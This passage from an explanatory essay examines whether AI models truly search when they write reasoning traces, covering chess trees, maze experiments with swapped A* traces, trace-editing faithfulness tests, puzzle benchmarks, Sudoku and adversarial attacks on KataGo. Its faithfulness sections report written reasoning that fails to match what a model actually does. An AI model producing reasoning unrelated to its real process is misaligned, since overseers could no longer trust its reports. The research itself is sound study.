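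For internal search, they trained the same model further on search trees written out as text, with positions that Stockfish had evaluated. The prompt sets the tree's breadth (how many moves to consider in each position) and its depth (how many moves further to look). In one example, with a breadth of three and a depth of one, the model first estimates every legal move and gives the highest value to a move to d6. It then takes its three favourite moves, writes the position after each, and estimates the opponent's replies. The opponent will choose the reply that is best for the opponent, so the revised value of a move $a$ is

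$$V(a) = 1 - \max_{b} Q(s_a, b)$$

where $s_a$ is the position after the move and $Q(s_a,b)$ is the opponent's estimated winning chance after replying with $b$. The percentages below are invented, but the ranking of the two named moves matches the example.

| Move | First estimate | Opponent's chance after the best reply | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to d6 | 55% | 60% | 40% |
| Capture on g6 | 50% | 10% | 90% |
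| Third candidate | 45% | 65% | 35% |

The model switched to the capture on g6, the only winning move. As in the Nim example, looking one move further corrected a wrong first judgement, but here no outside program compared the values or chose the move.

The model wrote a tree of the requested shape for 99.6% of 5,980 positions, wherever there were enough legal moves. It played better as the tree grew, up to a breadth of four and a depth of two. Schultz and colleagues stopped these games once one side had a decisive advantage because the model, like the network Ruoss and colleagues trained, sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions.

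Both results are consistent with the model using its tree, but neither proves that it does. A tree can have the right shape and still not affect the choice of move. A larger tree also takes more tokens to write, and Greenblatt's counting experiments showed that extra tokens can improve a model's answers even when they carry no information.

### Backtracking that training did not demonstrate

Gandhi's and Schultz's models trained on thousands of searches before writing any. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 model, differently. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues explain in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) that the training checked only whether the final answer was right, so a wrong chain of thought that ended in the right answer earned the same reward as a sound one.

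DeepSeek's researchers reported an "aha" moment, in which their model seemed to have a sudden realization partway through a problem. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1 as a model in which search-like reasoning emerged from training. Other researchers credit such models' success to behaviors like checking and backtracking. Valmeekam and colleagues argue, however, that a word like "aha" is poor evidence of what the model is doing, and that readers can easily find what they expect in dozens of pages of ordinary language.

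One way around this is to use problems with a known set of possibilities. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) call an exploration systematic if it takes only permitted steps, reaches a solution, and includes only steps that help find a solution or rule out an alternative. They tested reasoning models on eight tasks, including the 24 puzzle, and told them to write each step in a fixed format that a program could check.

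One way to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8 is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). One model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19, apparently without keeping track of what it had tried, but it eventually found a solution. Another alternated between two failed ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. In other cases, models used a number twice or went back to the wrong point after a dead end.

Lu and colleagues also explain why a careless search can look perfect on easy problems. Suppose that finding a solution takes $d$ decisions, that the solver has a chance $q$ at each decision of not overlooking the branch it needs, and that the problem has $m$ solutions. In their model, the chance of finding at least one is

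$$p = 1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With $q = 0.95$, the results are:

| Decisions needed | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

The formula assumes that the solutions are independent, although real solutions often share early steps. Still, it shows how a model could score well on a benchmark of short problems with several solutions each, despite a weakness that makes it fail on longer problems.

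Lu and colleagues measured coverage by asking six models to write out every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. For example, the letters A, A, B and C have 4!/2! = 12 distinct orderings. As the number of orderings grew, all six models eventually missed some, and coverage fell faster for the smaller models. The six included OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025, so the results don't show how well models from late 2026 would do.

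A search can also be good without being systematic in this sense. AlphaZero's search is selective, and a task that asks for every possibility penalizes that kind of selectivity. The repeated attempts and loops are stronger evidence against these models, because returning to a known failure with no new idea is not selective. They show that the models searched badly, which is different from producing text that only resembles a search.

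### Search traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues built a case of text that only resembles a search. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training text contained a maze, a record of the A* algorithm searching it, and a path to the goal. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest value of

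$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of steps taken to reach the square and $h$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance from there to the goal. The record notes each time the algorithm adds a square to its list or finishes with one. A checking program can therefore replay everything a model writes, and it rejects the record if any operation is wrong or if the final path differs from the one the search leads to.

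They then trained other models on "swapped" records, which paired each maze and its correct path with the A* search of a different maze. The swapped text still looked like a search but contained nothing useful about the maze in question. All the models in the table trained on mazes without loops.

| Training text | Solved, familiar kind of maze | Valid search record, among solved mazes | Solved, cave-like mazes |
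|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Correct search and path | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Another maze's search and correct path | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |

The models trained on swapped records did slightly better than the ones trained on correct searches, and far better than the ones that wrote no search. On a different kind of maze, one that can contain loops, the gap was much larger. Models trained on swapped records solved 89.1%, against 56.2% for those trained on correct searches. Swapping only some of the records lowered accuracy at first, but accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent text matters more than correct text. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) uses the same experiments to argue against calling such text "thinking".

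Further training that rewarded correct paths did not make the text more reliable. In the models trained on correct searches of mazes with loops, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of solved mazes with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The swapped records show that a model can benefit from writing something that looks like a search without searching in the text. The written operations described a different maze, so they couldn't have found the path. The extra tokens may have given the model more room to compute, but these results don't show how it used them.

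The model trained on correct searches may still have used them, since two models can reach similar accuracy by different methods. When it solved a maze of the familiar kind, 97.7% of its records passed a check that a single wrong operation would fail, and in those cases the path always matched the search. The connection between search and solution weakened on harder mazes. In another experiment, models trained on searches of up to 3,500 tokens solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8% of those solutions came with a valid search.

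Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that the length of the text does not reflect the difficulty of the maze. Their evidence supports this for unfamiliar mazes, where the length of the model's text had almost no correlation with the length of the A* search. On familiar mazes, though, the rank correlation was 0.98, so the model almost always wrote longer searches for harder mazes. They suggest this correlation is an artefact of the training data. That may be right, but a model that had learned to run A* on only one kind of maze would show the same pattern.

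### When learning from failed attempts pays off

Even if a model searches in its text, it may do no better than a system that samples many separate solutions and checks them. The dispute over pass@k shows how strong that simple method can be. Wolf and colleagues worked out when "in-context search", in which a model retries with its failed attempts in its context, needs fewer attempts than separate sampling.

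Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each with two options, and only one sequence is right. Independent random attempts succeed about once in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, tries. Suppose instead that after each failure the model correctly identifies its earliest mistake and never repeats it. It can make only one such mistake at each step, so it fails at most 20 times, and about ten times on average. Learning that the first step was wrong rules out half of all sequences, whereas learning only that the attempt failed rules out just one.

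Wolf and colleagues allow the model to be less reliable than this. When it blames a step for a failure, that step becomes less likely but not impossible. If the model has blamed a step $k$ times, the step's original probability $P_0$ changes in proportion to

$$P_0 \, e^{-\eta k}$$

where $\eta$ measures how strongly the model responds. The number of attempts it needs, to succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, is then at most about

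$$nWm + \frac{nW}{r\eta}\ln\frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{r^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of steps, $W$ the largest number of options at a step, and $\gamma$ the lowest probability the model originally gives to a correct next step. The model may need to make the same mistake $m$ times before it has at least a probability $r$ of identifying it. The important point is that the bound grows in proportion to $n$ if the other quantities stay fixed, whereas the number of separate attempts can grow exponentially.

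The improvement depends on finding mistakes early. Wolf and colleagues prove that if the model identifies only steps in the second half of a solution as wrong until it has eliminated all the wrong ones there, it learns nothing about its first step for an exponentially long time. In the 20-step problem, it could fail 1,000 times and still be no more likely to get the first step right. A small delay does less damage, but the damage grows exponentially with the number of steps between the mistake and the step the model identifies as wrong.

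In this model, making a step more likely is riskier than making it less likely. Mistakenly reinforcing a wrong step lowers the chance of success, and the model usually can't confirm that a step is right until it has solved the problem.

The theory also suggests how such a search could emerge when training rewards only answers. Suppose the model already writes several attempts and training adds one more. If its reflections are right with probability $r$ and otherwise blame a correct step, the best way to use them is the same rule for reducing probabilities, with

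$$\eta = \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

When reflections are right 90% of the time, each one should make the blamed step nine times less likely relative to the alternatives. At 60%, the factor should be only 1.5. Wolf and colleagues describe this as an idealization, not a model of how reinforcement learning proceeds. It shows what training would favour if it worked in such stages, but does not show that DeepSeek-R1 learned the rule.

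Their experiments support parts of the theory. They planted one error in arithmetic and equation-solving solutions and asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find it. The model often identified the right step, but sometimes chose a later one. They also took a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, cut its solutions to AIME problems about every 1,000 tokens, and estimated its chance of success from each point. In successful solutions the chance generally rose, with some setbacks, while in unsuccessful ones it fluctuated but stayed low. Most self-corrections changed the chance of success only slightly, though some lowered it and a few raised it a lot.

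We would expect this pattern if the model sometimes abandons a bad line of reasoning for a better one, but also if it stumbles on a better line as it continues to write. The theory assumes that the model never resumes a line it has marked as wrong, but real models do. Wolf and colleagues found that loops through rejected lines caused many of the failures, similar to what happened in Lu and colleagues' test, where a model repeated two ideas 90 times.

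### Editing the trace to test a search

If a model opens real alternatives, evaluates them correctly and chooses by the results, it has searched, even if it learned to do so by imitation. Gandhi's model imitates search programs, and Schultz's imitates trees that Stockfish evaluated. One could object that this isn't search because the models learned to write it, but a child who learned long division by copying a teacher still divides when given new numbers.

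The maze experiments show why neither a model's performance nor the look of its text can settle this. Researchers can test the fourth condition by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. In the chess example, they could raise the opponent's best chance after the capture on g6 from 10% to 95%. A model that chooses by comparing the values in its tree should then go back to d6, which is worth 40%. If it still captures, the tree probably didn't determine its choice.

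Several recent studies make edits of this kind. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) changes one variable in a model's own correct account of how a Python program runs, so each edit has exactly one correct result. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) adds a placebo, an edit that preserves the meaning and so should not change the answer. Without a placebo, a model that gets confused by any edit might seem to be following its written reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses chains of facts about made-up words, which a model can't have memorized in training, and combines edits to the facts with activation patching.

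Some models do follow edited text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tested a model that writes a chain of thought before making navigation decisions from images. Replacing its text with a fixed one ruined its decisions, but the model might just have copied words such as "turn right". A second test therefore altered the model's own description of the scene so that it led to a plausible but wrong conclusion, and performance collapsed by about as much. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) ran a similar test on reasoning models, placing a hint at the start of the chain of thought as if the model had written it.

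This is good evidence that text can control an answer, but it doesn't show that the model searches. A model that reads only its last conclusion and follows it would react the same way. Edits to the rejected alternatives would be more informative. If researchers changed a failed line in a Countdown record so that it reached the target, a model that searches should stop there and use that line. If they replaced all the failed lines with filler of the same length and the model did just as well, those lines had probably only provided extra computation.

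An answer that stays the same after an edit is harder to interpret. *Project Ariadne* (2026) contradicts one step in a model's reasoning, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the answers. A model that ignores its written reasoning would give the same answer, but so would a model that searches well, because it would notice the false step, go back and correct it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether the model returns to the planted mistake in the new text, then remove the correction and see whether the answer changes.

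## Whether stored answers and search hold up on unfamiliar problems

Researchers can also change the problem instead of the model's text. If instant answers are recalled, they should get worse first as problems become less like the training data, while a search that works from the rules should stay accurate longer. But a search that relies on learned guides to propose and judge its steps should fail where the guides fail, because the guides came from the same training as the instant answers.

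The searchless chess network passed a mild version of this test when it solved thousands of puzzles from positions it had never seen, though they were much like the positions it trained on. A harder test would change the kind of problem. It should put the instant version and the searching version through the same change, because otherwise a drop in accuracy might only mean that the new problems are harder.

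### Asking questions about unfamiliar categories

In Twenty Questions, a player tries to identify a hidden target with at most 20 yes-or-no questions. A good question splits the remaining possibilities evenly. If all the targets are equally likely and a share $q$ of them would give the answer "yes", the expected information gain of the question is

$$-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

With 16 possible animals, a question that is true of eight gains 1 bit, while "Is it a tiger?" gains only 0.34 bits.

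A program can search for the best question at every turn by listing possible targets, proposing questions, predicting the answers and calculating each question's gain. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) instead used this gain to train a small language model, so that the model would not have to calculate it during a game. GPT-5, a much larger model, estimated the answers for 200 animals. One version of the small model learned to ask its next question directly, and another learned to write out its reasoning first.

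Both versions were tested on animals that had not been targets in training, and on plants, celebrities and countries. The direct version did better than the untrained model on animals, celebrities and countries, but worse on plants. The version trained to reason solved the most games in all four categories. Writing out reasoning doesn't explain this lead on its own, because the untrained model's solve rate fell in every category when it was allowed to reason.

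This result only partly supports the prediction about recall. The direct version was less reliable outside animals, but a stored list of good questions about animals would be little help in identifying a country, so the direct version had probably learned something more general. The reasoning version was ahead but still solved only 43.3% of the animal games, 40.7% of the plant games and 17.3% of the celebrity games. All three test runs used the same trained models, with 50 games per category in each run, so retraining the models might change the ranking.

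Kriz and colleagues also tested BED-LLM, a method that searches for a question during the game, using the small model's guesses about targets and answers. It did only modestly better than the untrained model with reasoning, and in some categories it did worse than the untrained model without reasoning. A game with BED-LLM took 2,376 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds for the version of the model trained to reason. Another method, ASIG, used the same kind of guesses during training rather than during the game. The model trained with ASIG did no better than the untrained model when it asked questions directly.

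So poor guesses helped little before or during the game, which suggests that their quality mattered more than their timing. The reasoning version had learned from GPT-5's estimates, while the small model guided the search. A search guided by GPT-5 might have done much better, so the comparison doesn't show that search is useless here.

A misleading training set also hurt performance when the model reasoned. Kriz and colleagues trained a reasoning version on 100 mammals, so asking "Is it a mammal?" earned no reward because the answer was always yes. When they then told this version that the target could be any animal, it solved 16.7% of games, compared with 41.3% for a version trained on 100 varied animals. On targets that were not mammals, it did worse than the untrained model.

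### Larger puzzles, with and without thinking

Mathematics contests offer another test of familiarity, because older problems are more likely to have appeared in training data. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. With the same token budget, the models without thinking roughly matched the thinking models on MATH-500. They fell behind on the 2024 AIME and further behind on the 2025 AIME, although people had scored higher on the 2025 contest. We would expect the gap to widen like this if recall helped on the older problems, but Shojaee and colleagues note that the newer problems might demand more reasoning.

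They controlled the difficulty by using four puzzles that come in different sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The results fell into three ranges:

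| Puzzle size | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Small | as good or better, with fewer tokens | more tokens for little or no benefit |
| Medium | falls behind | clear advantage |
| Large | almost no correct solutions | almost no correct solutions |

Thinking therefore delayed the failure but didn't prevent it. As the thinking models approached the size at which they failed, they began to write less, even with most of their token allowance left. The non-thinking models also write out their moves one by one, so this compares two amounts of written work, and neither kind of model gives a strictly instant answer.

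Critics objected that some of the puzzles were unfair. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. At ten tokens per move, the list alone would need over 300,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models wrote a program for the 15-disk puzzle instead of listing the moves, with high accuracy and in fewer than 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

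In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The failures remained, because they began at seven or eight disks and at three pairs. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before the models ran out of space. The error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle. Random mistakes at a constant rate of one every 45 moves would spoil about half of all five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves, but Claude solved that puzzle almost every time.

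The programming test shows that the models knew a compact rule for the Tower of Hanoi, but they could have recalled it, since the program is a textbook example. Knowing the rule also didn't ensure they could carry it out. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same sizes. The same happened with a checker-jumping puzzle, where the supplied algorithm was a backtracking search.

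The River Crossing results are more informative about search. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule while other puzzles require a choice among alternatives. The number of possible positions makes the contrast clearer:

| Puzzle | Moves needed | Possible positions | Claude with thinking |
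|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | 3⁵ = 243 | nearly always solves it |
| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 3⁸ = 6,561 | nearly always fails |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | at most 2⁷ = 128 | fails |

In River Crossing with three pairs, six people and a boat can each be on either bank, so a program that kept a record of visited positions would have at most 128 to examine. The size of the search therefore can't explain why Claude failed. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training, but they had no access to the training data to confirm this. They also found a faulty check in one of Claude's attempts at the two-pair puzzle. Claude moved both actors across together, which is allowed because both agents stay behind, but then treated the resulting position as a problem. A search with faulty checks like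 this can discard a sequence of moves that would have solved the puzzle.

These models date from early 2025, so the sizes at which they failed are not limits on current systems. GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 scores hardly depended on its effort setting, so they don't show the same clear advantage for thinking, though the tasks are very different.

### A Sudoku network that left search nothing to do

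A Sudoku program makes it easier to see what search adds, because researchers can switch the search on and off without changing the network. Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, studied a program that starts by listing every digit each blank cell might hold. Its network crosses out digits it rates as unlikely. If several digits remain and the network can't narrow them down, the program guesses one and continues. An exact checker tests each finished grid, so the program never gives a wrong answer, though it may give none.

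Komissarov compared two ways of handling a dead end, restarting from the original puzzle and depth-first search, which returns to the last guess with an untried option. He combined each with three ways of choosing which cell to guess next, making six versions of the search, all using the same network.

On 6 × 6 puzzles with 20 clues, the number used in training, one forward pass filled in every blank cell correctly. All six versions solved all 180 test puzzles because no guesses were left for the search to make. Training encourages this because each puzzle has only one solution, so the network scores best by ruling out all the wrong digits at once.

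Komissarov then gave the same network puzzles with 14 clues. Every version of the search solved the same 137 puzzles (76.1%) and failed on the same 43. He checked whether the network's first pass had crossed out any digit that belonged to the solution:

| First pass | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every digit of the solution | 137 | 0 |
| Crossed out a digit of the solution | 0 | 43 |

Depth-first search can undo the program's guesses, but it can't restore a digit that the network has crossed out. If a cell needs a 4 and the first pass crosses it out, every later guess starts from a grid in which that cell can't be 4. Extra rounds of search therefore solved no additional puzzles. Backtracking did save work by reducing the number of wrong grids the program produced from 74,864 to 50.

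The 14-clue puzzles were unfamiliar in only one respect, because there are so few basic 6 × 6 Sudoku grids that nearly every test solution was a rearranged version of one from training. Komissarov found no such overlap in the 9 × 9 puzzles. There, the network still filled in almost every cell in one pass, but only about 58% of its entries were correct. Across three training runs, the program solved at most one of the 180 test puzzles, with or without depth-first search.

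Search became useful when the network could settle less in advance. In a second set of problems, the program had to colour 40 linked points with three colours so that no two linked points matched. Each point had three links on average, and the program started without any clues. Swapping any two colours throughout a valid colouring produces another valid colouring. Every point can therefore be any colour, so the network can't correctly rule anything out before the first guess.

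One pass settled only 1.4% of the points, so the program had to search. Depth-first search solved 0.3, 4.5 and 3.8 percentage points more problems than restarting did in three training runs, an average of 2.9. This is weak evidence for a small benefit, since accuracy ranged from about 5% to 32% between runs. AI agents carried out the whole study under Komissarov's direction, and he did not review all the code line by line, so an independent replication would be valuable.

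### A blind spot that search inherits in Go

The strongest evidence that search can share the weaknesses of the networks that guide it comes from KataGo, a Go program that works much like AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries solely to beat KataGo and found two weaknesses. One adversary gets KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game while KataGo is behind on points. The other gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

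| Attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early pass | none | 99.9% |
| Early pass | 8 | 15% or 88% |
| Ring capture | none | 100% |
| Ring capture | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring capture | 10 million | 72% |

In the second row, the adversary won 15% of games when it simulated KataGo without search, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. For the ring attack, the first two results are against a version of KataGo with a rule that stops it from passing too early, and the last is against the original, which is about equally strong.

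KataGo lost to the ring attack less often as it searched more, but the improvement was very slow. When it searched about 2,400 times as many positions, the adversary still won nearly three quarters of its games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Amateurs can beat the adversaries, which defeat KataGo by exploiting mistakes it makes in situations it would rarely meet when playing itself.

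The adversaries' win rates don't show how often KataGo would make such mistakes against ordinary opponents, because the adversaries could consult KataGo's network while they trained and searched, and they trained until they found a weakness. But the attack that exploits the ring weakness also worked against other leading Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

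### When more search can correct a guide

Averaging many estimates removes errors that differ from one position to the next, but not an error that all the positions share. Suppose a value network overrates every position in some part of a game by $b$, and also makes separate random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a search averages $n$ independent estimates, its typical error is

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

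With $b=0.4$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the error is 0.64 for one position, 0.403 for 100 and 0.400 for 10,000. A real tree search doesn't take a simple average of independent estimates, but it has the same problem if the network misjudges every position the search reaches.

The search can correct a shared error if it reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly, or one where the rules decide the result. KataGo could search two moves ahead and find that an early pass loses, because two passes in a row end the game. The ring attack is harder to detect, probably because the network keeps rating the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. Searching ten million positions per move often failed to reveal the danger in time.

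Another remedy is to make the guide's errors vary. Swapping all the 1s and 7s in a Sudoku puzzle doesn't change the rules, but Komissarov's network sometimes crossed out different digits after such a swap. He therefore ran the network on eight relabelled copies of each 14-clue puzzle, translated the results back, and kept any digit that survived in at least one copy. This raised the share of puzzles the program solved from 76.1% to 100% without retraining. Eight passes over identical copies did not change any of the 43 harmful first passes, so the extra computation helped only because the copies were different.

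The errors were still far from independent. With one copy, the network crossed out a needed digit in 23.9% of puzzles. If the errors had been independent, four copies would all have failed together in about 0.3% of puzzles ($0.239^4$), but the combined result was missing a needed digit in 5.0%. The program recovered from these errors because it used new relabellings on every pass. When Komissarov relabelled the digits at random during training, accuracy on the 9 × 9 puzzles rose from below 1% to 96.5%, and the network still filled in nearly all of each grid at once.

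In the colouring problems, improving the guide helped more than adding search. With four links per point instead of three, the program solved nothing. Giving it twelve times as much search raised its accuracy to 1.9% at best, while training on four times as many sample solutions for each problem raised it to about 15%. Each figure comes from a single run. A conventional backtracking program, which checks the rules exactly and learns nothing, typically solved these problems in about a millisecond. Such a program also works on unfamiliar problems, as long as they are small enough, because it never discards an option that the rules still allow.

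Exact search of that kind is infeasible in Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible positions. A Go program needs a learned judgement of unfinished games, so its developers have to correct blind spots largely through training. They have had only partial success. Wang and colleagues found that the ring weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against their attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites later defences, including a network with a different design and an update meant to make KataGo "partially resistant" to ring-shaped groups.
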